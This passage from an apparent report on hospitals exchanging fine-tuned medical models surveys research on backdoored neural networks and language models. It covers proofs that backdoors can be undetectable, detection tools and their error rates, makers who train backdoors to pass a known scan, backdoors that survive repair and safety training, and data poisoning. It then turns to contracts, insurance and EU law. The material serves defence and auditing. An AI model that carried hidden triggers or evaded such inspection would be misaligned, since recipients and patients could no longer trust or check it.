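*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to neural networks in general, provided the maker obfuscates the model after training. Obfuscating a model means rewriting it so that it behaves the same but nobody can work out how it does so. The proof assumes that a very strong form of obfuscation, called indistinguishability obfuscation, exists. For language models, it also assumes a suitable method of hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

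Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", and obfuscation of this strength is still far too slow to use. Their proof compares an altered obfuscated model with a clean obfuscated one, so it does not apply to recipients of ordinary weights, such as hospitals. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, a separate construction for transformers, the type of network behind most modern language models, does not need obfuscation but falls short of full white-box undetectability.

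Proofs of undetectability come closer to covering image models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves that backdoors in pretrained image classifiers, including transformers, can be computationally undetectable. However, the proof compares the altered model with a slightly noisy copy of the clean model, not with the clean model itself.

### A backdoor that unlimited computing cannot detect

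All these white-box results leave open the possibility that a recipient with enough computing power could find the backdoor. In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, closed off that possibility for networks with many layers that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the n input numbers by a fixed table of random numbers, drawn from a normal distribution, and passes on only m numbers, where m is much smaller than n. Training never changes this layer.
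- The remaining layers stretch or shrink the distance between two points only within set limits. The ratio of the upper limit to the lower one is β.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range.

For any input, the backdoor lets the maker find a collision, which is a different input that gives almost the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues measure this advantage by dividing the smallest gap between outputs that an efficient algorithm can achieve without the backdoor by the largest gap the maker ever has to accept. A result above 1 means that the maker can always find a closer match than any efficient algorithm can without the backdoor.

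They proved that a maker can alter any efficient training procedure that meets the three conditions so that

total variation distance ≤ roughly √(m/n)

maker's advantage ≥ roughly 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm))

If a network compresses 10,000 input numbers to 100, the total variation distance between the clean and altered models is roughly √(100/10,000) = 0.1. The maker's advantage scales as 2¹⁰⁰/(1,000β), or about 10²⁷/β.

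These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they show only the scale of the effect. Including the logarithm in the first bound would raise 0.1 to about 0.2, before any constant. β can also be very large. With a common setting for the simple function applied after each layer, β grows 100-fold with every layer, even if the layers otherwise preserve distances perfectly. In this example, the guaranteed advantage would fall to about 10 million for a network with 10 layers and below 1 for one with 14, at which point the theorem would guarantee the maker no advantage. A network that compressed its inputs more could have more layers before the guarantee disappeared.

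The first bound is close to the best possible. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe an efficient test with an advantage of about √(m/n), so an altered model differs slightly from a clean one. But with an advantage near 0.1, B would need roughly 100 independently trained models from the same maker for convincing evidence.

Even with unlimited computing power, a recipient could not tell an altered model from a clean one by trying every input and finding the collisions, because both kinds of model contain them. The maker of an altered model already knows where some of its collisions are, but the recipient cannot tell that from the weights.

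The earlier backdoor for random Fourier features was undetectable, but by this measure it gave its maker no special power. Bogdanov and colleagues report that an outsider without the key can efficiently do better than the maker can with it.

The backdoor designed by Bogdanov and colleagues looks much stronger in small experiments. In a single layer that compressed 100 inputs to 10, the outputs of the maker's colliding pair differed by 0.00000000016, while the best of three search methods got no closer than 0.03. But the statistical guarantee no longer holds when the maker's pair is that close. Bogdanov and colleagues think efficient tests would still fail to detect the backdoor, but they have not proved it.

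### Does it follow that no recipient can ever rule out a backdoor?

The theorems seem to support a sweeping conclusion: no recipient can ever rule out a backdoor. To reach it, one has to accept five premises:

1. Makers can plant backdoors that no test of the weights will detect.
2. The mathematical problems behind the proofs are as hard as cryptographers believe.
3. The proofs cover the model that the recipient has.
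4. The hidden behavior is harmful.
5. The recipient has no evidence apart from the weights.

The theorems establish that makers can plant such backdoors in some networks. They assume that certain problems are hard to solve, and those assumptions still look sound. In November 2026, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on some lattice problems with a special algebraic structure, but the lattice-based backdoor proofs rely on lattices without that structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, reports no better attack on these unstructured lattices and describes the case for their security as stronger than before. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed weaknesses in other cryptography that protects the internet, but these do not affect the US government's new standards for quantum-resistant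 cryptography.

Part of the July theorem would hold even if the lattice problems it relies on turned out to be easy. Outsiders could then find collisions as well as the maker can, but B still could not tell whether A had planted any, because the bound on total variation distance does not assume that the problems are hard.

The argument is much weaker for the models that institutions exchange. A's model is a transformer, which first looks up a list of numbers for each token. Training adjusts those numbers, so the model has no fixed random layer. The limit on shrinking distances also fits poorly, because a good summarizer should give nearly the same summary for two notes that differ only in wording. Even ordinary classifiers probably fall outside the theorem, since they end by reducing many numbers to a few categories. Only the condition on whole-number inputs is easy to meet, because computers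 already store text and images as whole numbers.

This does not make transformers safe. Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that their result extends to other compressing first layers, and somebody may prove a similar theorem for transformers. For now, B has neither a proof that inspection must fail on A's model nor an inspection method that is sure to work.

The proven behavior is also not always the kind a hospital would fear most. The 2022 black-box result lets the maker get any output it wants, including a missed tumor, while the July theorem gives it only collisions. These could do harm in a system that compares scans with past cases, where a heavily altered scan might pass for the original. But the theorem does not let the maker choose the output, so it does not show that a model could be made to omit an allergy on command. Bogdanov and colleagues leave stronger forms of control as an open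 question.

B usually has more than just the weights, contrary to the premise. It may know who trained the model and hold an attestation of how they did it. It can also restrict who can add text to the records the model reads. These measures can make a backdoor unlikely or hard to use, but they don't prove that there is none.

### Whether the possibility matters to a hospital

To put the theorem into practice, an attacker needs the skill to plant the backdoor, a reason to do so, and a way of getting the trigger into B's records later. Few people would gain from corrupting patient summaries. A model that approves insurance claims or prescriptions for addictive drugs is more like the bank's loan model, because people would pay to change its decisions.

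For a summarizer, ordinary errors are a more pressing danger than backdoors. Even if the 92% sensitivity on A's card is accurate, the model will omit some patients' allergies without any attack. B would be unwise to spend its whole testing budget on backdoors and skip the accuracy test.

The theorems mainly limit what the hospitals can honestly claim. An inspection that finds nothing does not justify saying that the weights contain no backdoor. A can truthfully say that it planted none, that it knows of none, and which tests it ran. Such tests may still be worth running, because real attackers may use cruder backdoors than the ones in the proofs. Experiments would have to measure how often the tests catch those.

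### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A recipient might be able to remove a backdoor that it cannot detect. The 2024 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues compares this to washing your hands without first checking for germs, which does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers, wrapping around like a clock after reaching a maximum, and gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To find x + y without requesting it directly, a user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two answers. The user repeats this with a new u each time and takes the most common result. Each query looks random, so the queries rarely trigger an error planted at one particular x and y.

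Goldwasser and Shafer's team proved that something similar works for models when the true relationship between inputs and answers is simple. If the relationship is a straight-line formula, B would pick two random inputs that lie on a straight line with the patient's record, run the model on both, and extend the line to estimate the answer for the patient. B would repeat this and take the median, so that a few corrupted answers made no difference. A trigger in the patient's record would have no effect, because B never gives the model that record.

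The errors grow with the number of inputs, although the number of questions does not. To guarantee a final error of at most δ for a model with n inputs, the basic method needs the model to be accurate to within δ/(20n) on nearly all combinations of input values. For a risk score with 100 inputs and a tolerable error of 0.1, that is 0.00005. The proof also requires inputs spread evenly over a known range, which patients' records are not. The team has similar results for more complex formulas and for some yes-or-no problems, including those that a shallow decision tree can solve. No such formula turns clinical notes into a summary, so B cannot clean A's model this way.

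B could also leave the backdoor in place and try to catch the trigger when it arrives. Christiano and colleagues proved that this is possible for any kind of model that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, as long as the backdoor changes few enough outputs and the trigger is chosen at random rather than by the attacker. If all inputs are equally likely, checking an input to a decision tree takes no longer than making one prediction. But if strong obfuscation is possible, no efficient check works for every program of moderate size, and large neural networks can represent such programs.

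## How well hidden behavior is detected in practice

Hospital B has no inspection method that is sure to work on hospital A's model, but researchers have built many that work some of the time. The best ones catch nearly every backdoor that wasn't designed to evade them, but they do much worse when one was, so a model that passes may still have a backdoor.

### The TrojAI tests

IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI program to find out how well a recipient can detect backdoors (which it calls trojans). Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe the results in the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. Like B, TrojAI's hypothetical recipient has finished weights from somebody else and little or no information about their training.

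The test teams trained 19,264 models and planted backdoors in about half of them. They gave the competing research teams some of the models, labeled to show which had backdoors, and the researchers used these to write detection software. The standards agency NIST then ran the software on models the researchers had never seen, using machines cut off from the internet. NIST did not send out the test models because researchers could then have examined suspicious ones by hand, and the program's goal was to develop tools that worked automatically.

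The program came to rank detectors mainly by AUROC, a measure of how well they separated backdoored models from clean ones. The models ranged from tiny malware classifiers to language models with 9 billion weights. Only 194 of the 19,264 models were large language models, so most of the evidence concerns models unlike A's.

### Statistics on the weights

The quickest method examines a model's weights without running it. For each layer, software computes summary figures such as the largest, smallest and average weight, along with the singular values. It trains a classifier on these figures from many models known to be clean or backdoored. The classifier then estimates the probability that a new model has a backdoor.

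In TrojAI, detecting hidden behavior worked very well on some small models. One team's software checked all the models in a malware round in about ten minutes, with an AUROC of 0.99. Its AUROC was 0.95 in a language round, but only 0.75 on models that locate objects in images and 0.72 in a later malware round.

The same team found that detection got worse as models got larger, even with the same training data and type of trigger. A large model can hold a backdoor in many small weight changes instead of the few large ones a small model needs. The decline may also be partly because larger models produce more summary figures, so the classifier needs more examples to learn from. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites work showing a similar pattern for adapters, with AUROC falling from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 for models with 7 billion.

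*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, February 2026) reports the best published result for adapters. For each of three language models with 2 to 3 billion weights, its detector correctly classified all 50 clean and all 50 backdoored adapters in the test. The detector is based on the reasoning that a backdoor is a simple rule and should therefore concentrate an adapter's changes in a few directions. It takes five statistics from each of four matrices in one layer and combines the 20 numbers into a score.

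Even with no misses among 50 backdoored adapters, the true miss rate for one model could be nearly 6%. The test was also made easier by using backdoors with the same two triggers as those the detector had learned from. B would find the method hard to use because the detector first needs about 400 clean adapters and 100 backdoored ones for each base model, and few hospitals have a collection of backdoored adapters.

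### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion works backwards from the misbehavior to the input that causes it. For an image model, the software starts with ordinary images and repeatedly calculates changes to a small patch that push the model toward a different answer. If one small patch switches almost every image to the same answer, it may be a planted trigger.

Trigger search takes far more computing than weight statistics, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the program's most successful approach, especially as models grew. The best team's AUROC was above 0.9 in 15 of the 17 rounds for which they list results. On the object-detection models where weight statistics scored 0.75, the best trigger search scored 0.93.

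Searching for a text trigger is harder because software can't adjust a word gradually, the way it adjusts the color of a pixel. Researchers at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts therefore built a tool, BAIT, that searches for the planted response instead. A language model writes one token at a time. If somebody has trained it to produce a fixed sentence, it tends to finish that sentence once it has the first token, even without the trigger. BAIT uses this tendency in four steps:

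1. It gives the model a set of ordinary prompts.
2. It adds one token from the vocabulary as the start of the answer and lets the model continue.
3. It measures how probable the same continuation is across all the prompts.
4. It repeats this for every token in the vocabulary, and flags the model if any continuation scores above 0.9.

On 125 language models, BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older search methods. It also scored perfectly in a TrojAI language round, but that round's test set had only 12 models.

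A detector can score perfectly on 12 models and still do poorly on models with less reliable triggers. In a follow-up test, the test team ran the four best detectors from that round on models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. All four had scored 1.00 on the original models, but their scores on the new ones varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, weaker triggers had made little difference.

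BAIT also depends on the planted response being fixed text. It would probably miss a backdoor that made A's model leave out allergies, because there would be no fixed sentence for the model to finish. This helps explain why Reese and colleagues describe today's largest language models as an unsolved security problem despite the perfect scores. Newer attacks can use an idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger, and there are too many possible triggers to search.

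### Clean models that look backdoored

False alarms were a problem throughout the TrojAI program. One cause was what the program called natural trojans, which are shortcuts a model learns by accident and that someone could exploit much like a planted trigger. For example, a model might learn to recognize cows by the grass behind them.

The test team took each research team's best detector from a round and looked for clean models that at least half of these detectors misclassified. In most of the 12 rounds it examined, such models made up 4 to 14% of the clean models. They were not always the same kind of model, but many had gone through more adversarial training, which is meant to make models resist deliberately misleading inputs.

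The team then designed small patches to make traffic-sign models fail. The patches worked on some clean models as well as on backdoored ones, but the accidental weaknesses were less reliable than planted triggers, which worked almost every time.

A false alarm of this kind may still be useful to B. If a trigger search found that A's model ignores allergies listed under a certain heading, B would want to know about it even if nobody had planted the behavior.

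### Comparing the model with a clean base

If B has the base model from which A started, it can subtract the base's weights from A's and examine only what fine-tuning changed. In November 2026, Khilar used this to find a trigger word without running the suspect model:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's to get the change, ΔW.
2. Run the trusted base model to find the list of numbers, xₖ, that represents each token k when it reaches a given layer. Then compute σₖ = ‖ΔW xₖ‖, which measures how much fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token.
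3. Do the same for several fine-tuned models known to be clean, and find the average μₖ and standard deviation sₖ of each token's score.
4. Compute zₖ = (σₖ − μₖ) / sₖ and report the token with the highest value in any of the layers scanned.

The third step is essential because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to raise the scores of the same tokens. The raw scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

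In one example, the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:". The method ranked all 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary and put "ledger" first. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases, across two model designs. Knowing part of the trigger is more useful than a probability, because B could type the word into the model and see what happens.

The models had well under a billion weights, and their only task was answering questions about capital cities. B would also need the right base model and at least five clean models fine-tuned from it. If A had named T5-Base but started from Clinical-T5, the difference would include everything the model had learned from the Boston notes, and the trigger could be much harder to pick out.

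### Audits by AI agents

An auditor can also combine methods and follow up on anything that looks odd. Human experts can do this but are scarce, so researchers have tried using AI agents instead.

*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the strongest public models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as auditors of 217 checkpoints. The researchers had planted backdoors in 114 by editing the weights directly, and the other 103 were ordinary public models. The auditing model had up to two hours to examine each checkpoint's weights and run it, with no clean version for comparison and no hint of what to look for. It then had to answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined".

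| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Backdoored | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Backdoored | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

GPT-6 Astra did not label any model clean, so it never labeled a backdoored model clean. Claude Opus 5.5 did label some models clean, including 47 that had backdoors. Both agents rarely reported a backdoor in a clean model, so a report from either is worth following up.

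Zeng and colleagues also built an automatic detector, partly from measurements that AI agents had found useful. In testing, it caught 32 of 35 backdoored checkpoints (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). All the backdoored checkpoints were variants of three base models, edited in much the same way, so neither the detector nor the agents have been shown to find other kinds of backdoor equally well.

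*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a scanner that combines several kinds of evidence. The scanner labeled four of five backdoored models as backdoored, and labeled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. Such a tool can help an investigator decide where to look, but it cleared none of the 22 models, so a hospital that required clearance before installation would have had to reject even the clean ones.

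### What a flag is worth

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a test catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. About 91% of the models it flags would then be clean. The 1 in 1,000 figure is only for illustration, because nobody knows the real proportion.

Among 100,000 models, 100 have backdoors and the test flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean models. The proportion of flagged models that are really backdoored is therefore

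0.001 × 0.95 / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 95 / 1,094 ≈ 9%

About ten in every eleven flagged models are clean. With the error rates of Zeng and colleagues' automatic detector, fewer than 1% of flagged models would be backdoored. B should therefore treat a flag as a reason to investigate, not as grounds for accusing A.

A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Among the models flagged by the first test, a second with the same error rates would flag about 90 of the 95 backdoored models but only 10 of the 999 clean ones, so 90% of the models that failed both tests would be backdoored. But the TrojAI results suggest that detectors often make the same mistakes, since some clean models were wrongly flagged by at least half of them. B would learn more by combining different methods, such as a trigger search and a comparison with the base model, than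 by running two similar ones.

Of the 98,906 models that pass the 95% test, only 5 have backdoors, or about 1 in 20,000. A "clean" verdict from Claude Opus 5.5 is much less reassuring. Based on its results in the table, it would lower the risk only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,300.

### When the maker knows the test

The calculation treats 95% as a fixed property of the test, like the sensitivity of a blood test. But unlike a disease, somebody who plants a backdoor can study the detector. The 95% comes from a particular collection of backdoors, usually ones that researchers made without trying to defeat that detector. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues state this assumption and leave the case of a maker who knows their method as an open problem.

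Khilar tested a scan against makers who anticipated it. The scan found the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors but in 0 of 16 whose maker had anticipated the scan, and 12 of those 16 backdoors still worked. In another experiment, the maker trained eight models, using two different triggers, to pass the scan. The scan did not identify the trigger in any of them, and the training did not affect the backdoors or the models' ordinary accuracy.

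Suppose every backdoored model in the screening example came from a maker like this, and the test missed all 100. It would still flag 999 clean models, because honest makers have done nothing to avoid being flagged. About 1 in 990 of the models that passed would have a backdoor. The hospital would investigate 999 innocent senders and be no safer than without the test.

The tests' true sensitivity depends on who is planting backdoors, which B can't measure. Published figures may be a fair guide to how well tests detect crude backdoors planted by people who didn't expect anyone to look, but they are little help in predicting whether B would catch a capable attacker targeting a particular hospital. B can make such an attacker's work a little harder by not announcing which tests it will run.

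### Why removal remains unsolved

If B found a backdoor, it could throw the model away or try to repair it. TrojAI tested repairs in its final year and scored them with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (S₀ − S₁)/S₀ × A₁/A₀

S is how often the trigger works and A is the model's ordinary accuracy, with 0 marking values before the repair and 1 marking values after it. A perfect repair scores 1. A repair scores close to 0 if it removes the backdoor but ruins the model's accuracy, or if it leaves both the backdoor and the accuracy unchanged.

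In a published snapshot of results for language models, the team with the highest average fidelity scored 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66% of the time in the models it had repaired. Another team reduced that rate to about 40%, but its repaired models scored 25% on a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, the same as guessing.

Reese and colleagues warn that even when a repair seems to work, defenders can't be sure that no hidden behavior is left. The TrojAI testers measured success using the trigger, which they knew because they had planted it, but B would know only the triggers it had found.

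B cannot rely on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor. In experiments that Reese and colleagues review, backdoors survived several kinds of safety training, and training against bad behavior sometimes made a model recognize its trigger more precisely. They also describe a study in which 0.1% of the text used for a model's original training was poisoned. Three of the four kinds of planted harm were still measurable after later safety training, and the simplest kind persisted when only 0.001% of the text was poisoned. A backdoor could therefore reach B from the base model's training data even if neither hospital had done anything wrong.

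### What hospital B could run today

With one graphics processor and an engineer who has worked with language models, B could reasonably do the following after confirming the file's signature and parent model:

- Compare A's weights with the base model's. Zeng and colleagues advise model platforms to do this, because fine-tuning usually changes weights broadly, while the backdoors they studied changed a few by a lot. A strange pattern is a reason to ask A how it trained the model.
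- Run a trigger search such as BAIT. It would look for planted text, such as a malicious link, but not for omissions.
- Have an AI agent audit the checkpoint. If the agent runs on an AI company's servers, it may send them whatever A's model writes, which could include patients' details. B must first check that its agreement with A allows this.
- Test the model on pairs of notes that differ only in a heading, a template or an odd phrase, and compare the summaries. This is unlikely to hit on a secret trigger, but it could reveal accidental shortcuts.

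B should record the checks it ran and what it found, and limit what a backdoor could do. Zeng and colleagues recommend restricting what a model can access, logging what it does, and having a person approve any action with serious consequences. A model that drafts summaries, for example, doesn't need internet access or permission to change patients' records.

The most useful protection for B's patients may be for B's record system to print the coded allergy list, taken directly from the patient's record, next to every summary. This would not require checking the weights. The doctor would see any coded allergy the model left out, whether the cause was a backdoor, a shortcut or an ordinary mistake. The list would miss allergies that appear only in the free text.

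## What contracts and regulators require of sender and recipient

After all its tests, hospital B still won't know whether some of hospital A's claims are true. A contract can require A to pay if those claims are false. Regulators also impose duties on the hospitals that no contract can remove, and B may take on more when it fine-tunes the model.

### Warranties, disclaimers, indemnities and caps

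Four kinds of clause determine which hospital bears a loss:

- A warranty is a promise that a statement is true. If A warrants that it removed every patient's name and it missed some, B can claim its losses without showing that A was careless.
- A disclaimer is a refusal to make such promises, often in the words "as is".
- An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's losses from certain events, such as a lawsuit by a patient.
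- A liability cap is the most that one party can owe the other.

A warranty is most useful for claims that B can't check but somebody might check later. B never sees A's notes, but a regulator or an auditor may, and if the notes show that a claim was false, B could recover its losses from A. The warranty is worth nothing if nobody discovers that the claim was false or if A can't pay.

An indemnity can be better than a warranty when nobody knows why the model failed. If the indemnity covers any claim by a patient harmed by the model's output, B doesn't have to prove whether a backdoor, a shortcut or an ordinary mistake caused the model to omit an allergy.

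A disclaimer leaves B with the risk that A's claims about the model are false, including those B can't check. If A's model card gives a sensitivity of 92% but the license disclaims all warranties, B may have no remedy under the contract when the true figure is 80%. B should therefore have the contract list the model card entries that A warrants.

A warranty that "to A's knowledge" the weights contain no backdoor covers only what A knew. Without that qualifier, A is liable even for a backdoor that someone planted in the base model years earlier. A reasonable compromise is for A to give unqualified warranties about its own actions, such as which notes and base model it used, and to add the qualifier to warranties about facts that neither hospital can establish.

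### The terms that come with published models

Permissive open licenses offer almost no protection to recipients. BioMistral-7B is released under Apache 2.0, a standard software license that provides the work "as is" and excludes nearly all liability. Anyone who redistributes the model may add a warranty at their own risk. If A fine-tuned BioMistral-7B, it could give B a warranty that the model's makers never gave A.

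Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024), which cover its open medical models, put more of the risk on the recipient. Google does not warrant that the models are fit for any purpose, or even that it has the right to supply them. It accepts no liability for damages except where the law requires it. The recipient must also indemnify Google if the recipient's use of a model injures someone.

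Suppose A fine-tuned one of these models and sent it to B, and an injured patient of B sued Google. B would have to cover whatever part of Google's costs arose from B's use of the model. A might have to contribute too, because under the terms, distributing a model counts as using it.

A would have to give B a copy of the terms, mark the files it had changed, and make Google's use restrictions binding on B. One restriction bans any use that could lead a health regulator to treat Google as the "manufacturer" of a medical device. Google can end the agreement if it reasonably concludes that a regulator may treat it that way because of B's use, even if B has broken no rule. B would then have to delete every copy of the model, including its own fine-tuned version. Google can also change the restrictions by updating its *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which is part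 of the agreement.

Gated research licenses are stricter about use. The terms for UNI, Harvard's pathology model, would bar B from using it to diagnose patients, however well it performed in B's tests. A hospital that wants to use such a model for patient care has to negotiate a separate agreement.

Some terms could stop a recipient from testing for privacy leaks. Google's *Medical AI Foundations Checkpoints*, which sets terms for an earlier group of models, forbids using them to recreate training data, but testing for memorization involves attempting this. B should ask for written permission to run such tests and agree on what it will do with any patient details it finds.

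### What a capped indemnity is worth

Suppose A charges B $20,000 a year for its model and indemnifies B against patients' claims, up to one year's fee. The model omits an allergy, a patient wins $2 million from B, and B spends another $300,000 on its defense. The table shows how different terms would divide the $2.3 million.

| Terms of A's indemnity | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|
| Free model, capped at the fees paid | $0 | $2,300,000 |
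| Capped at one year's fee | $20,000 | $2,280,000 |
| Capped at three years' fees | $60,000 | $2,240,000 |
| Capped at $1 million | $1,000,000 | $1,300,000 |
| No cap, but A can pay only $1.5 million | $1,500,000 | $800,000 |

If A's liability is capped at one year's fee, A pays less than 1% of the loss. If the cap applies to all claims in a year combined, A pays $20,000 in total even when the same defect injures ten patients.

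A has good reason to want a cap, though. If the chance of such a claim is 1 in 200 each year, B's expected loss is $11,500 a year. An unlimited indemnity would transfer all of that, more than half the fee, to A. The capped one transfers only $100 a year, which also gives A little financial reason to test the model more carefully.

The hospitals could agree on a higher liability cap for patient injuries and leaked patient records, with a higher fee to pay for it. In *Hospitals are fueling AI innovation, should they own a piece of it?*, Metnick and Rozier-Byrd advise hospitals that work with AI developers to negotiate indemnities, data security warranties, and a clear division of liability if a model fails. A hospital that downloads a model under standard terms cannot negotiate any of these.

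None of these clauses binds an injured patient, who can still sue either hospital. They only determine how the hospitals share the cost afterwards.

### Promises about data, defects and deletion

B should ask A to warrant that it lawfully used A's patients' notes for training and may share the resulting model. The warranty doesn't make B's own use lawful or replace the assessment of A's training that European regulators expect from B. If a data protection authority orders B to delete the model, B must do so and then claim the replacement cost from A.

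A's warranty should also cover the base model, as far as A can warrant it. A knows whether it had permission to use its own notes, but it may know only what others have published about the data behind Clinical-T5. A should tell B which statements it is repeating from others.

After the transfer, each hospital will learn things the other needs to know. A might discover that some test patients were also in the training data, or read about a backdoor in the base model. B might notice that the model omits allergies. The contract should require each to warn the other, within a day or two if patients are in danger. A also needs an up-to-date list of everyone who has the model, so B must report any copies it passes on. Google's terms allow it to update its medical models but don't require it to tell recipients about defects.

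A recall clause should distinguish urgent from routine withdrawals. If a model omits allergies, B should stop using it at once. If A retrains the model because a patient withdrew her consent, B may need a few weeks to repeat its fine-tuning and tests, which the clause can allow if the law permits the delay.

The recipient can certify that it has deleted the weights, but the sender can't check whether a copy remains on a backup disk or a researcher's laptop. The sender could require the recipient to log every copy from the start, which would at least make the recipient less likely to overlook one by accident.

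An audit right lets one hospital inspect the other's records or have an independent expert do so. B could use it to have an auditor check A's training records inside A's secure research environment. The right is useless if A has thrown the records away, so A should also agree to keep the build records, the list of training notes and the test results for as long as B uses the model.

### Insurers' exclusions

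An indemnity from A may depend on A's insurance, and insurers have started to exclude AI. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes some invasions of privacy.
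- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that covers products and completed work.

Insurers choose whether to add these exclusions. As of July 2026, ISO's parent company, Verisk, didn't know how many had. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expected insurers to adopt the exclusions quickly, though some might charge extra to cover AI instead. Policies that don't mention AI may already cover it. No leading court case yet shows how judges will read the new exclusions.

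The products exclusion could matter most for A. If A's policy contains it and A's model injures one of B's patients, A might have to pay the indemnity itself. General liability policies also often limit cover for liabilities the policyholder takes on by contract, so A should show its insurer the indemnity before signing it.

B would usually claim on its malpractice insurance when a treatment error injures a patient. The ISO forms don't apply to malpractice policies, but B should check its own policy for a similar exclusion, along with the policy that covers its directors. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for directors' insurance, which extends to claims about an organization's AI policies and procedures. That exclusion could apply to a lawsuit accusing B's board of approving the model without proper checks.

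It is unclear whether the ISO exclusions apply to every model that hospitals exchange. A's summarizer is generative because it writes text. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* distinguishes generative AI from AI that processes data to make decisions, so the exclusions may not apply to a model that only labels an X-ray as normal or abnormal. Lawyers could argue over whether the exclusions apply to a classifier built from a generative model.

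### Fine-tuning under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives most duties to the "provider", which develops an AI model or system and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. A "deployer", which uses a system professionally, has fewer duties. B's fine-tuning could make B the provider of a general-purpose model or of a high-risk system, or it could do neither.

General-purpose models, such as large language models, can perform a wide range of tasks. Their providers must document the model, publish a summary of its training content and have a copyright policy. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Their duties then cover only the modification.

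B's fine-tuning would fall far below that limit. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Suppose the base model has 8 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens, and B trains all the weights on 1.4 billion tokens, about three passes through 380,000 notes:

original training ≈ 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations

B's fine-tuning ≈ 6 × 8 billion × 1.4 billion ≈ 7 × 10¹⁹ operations

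B would need about 3,500 times as much computing to reach a third of what the original took. If nobody knows how much computing the original took, the guidelines set the limit at a third of 10²³ operations, which is still about 500 times what B would use. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but B's position here is fairly safe.

High-risk systems are a more serious concern. Their providers must manage risks, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation and show that the system complies. Under Article 25 of the Act, another organization becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

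- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use
- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk

A modification is substantial if the original provider didn't plan for it in its assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk rules or changes the purpose the provider assessed. Fine-tuning on B's notes could easily affect accuracy, so it may well qualify unless A planned for recipients to do this. The law sets no numerical threshold like the one for general-purpose models.

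Article 25 also requires A, the original provider, to give B, the new one, the information and technical access it needs. But A can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. B should check for such a statement before signing, because if there is one, B could have to document training data it has never seen, without a right to A's help.

If A sends only weights, it may not have supplied an "AI system", because the Act treats a model as one component of a system. B would then build the system and be its provider from the start, without Article 25 having to make it one. Component suppliers must agree in writing with the provider on what information and help they will give, with an exception for many free and open-source components.

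Whether the summarizer is high-risk under the Act depends on other laws. Medical software is high-risk if it is a medical device that an independent body must assess before sale. Devices that hospitals make for themselves don't go through that assessment, so they seem to fall outside this category. The Act separately lists certain uses as high-risk, including emergency triage of patients. If B retrained A's summarizer to decide which emergency patients doctors see first, B would become the provider of a high-risk system.

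The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties of providers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Enforcement of those duties by the Commission's AI Office |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as emergency triage |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
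| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older systems intended for public authorities |

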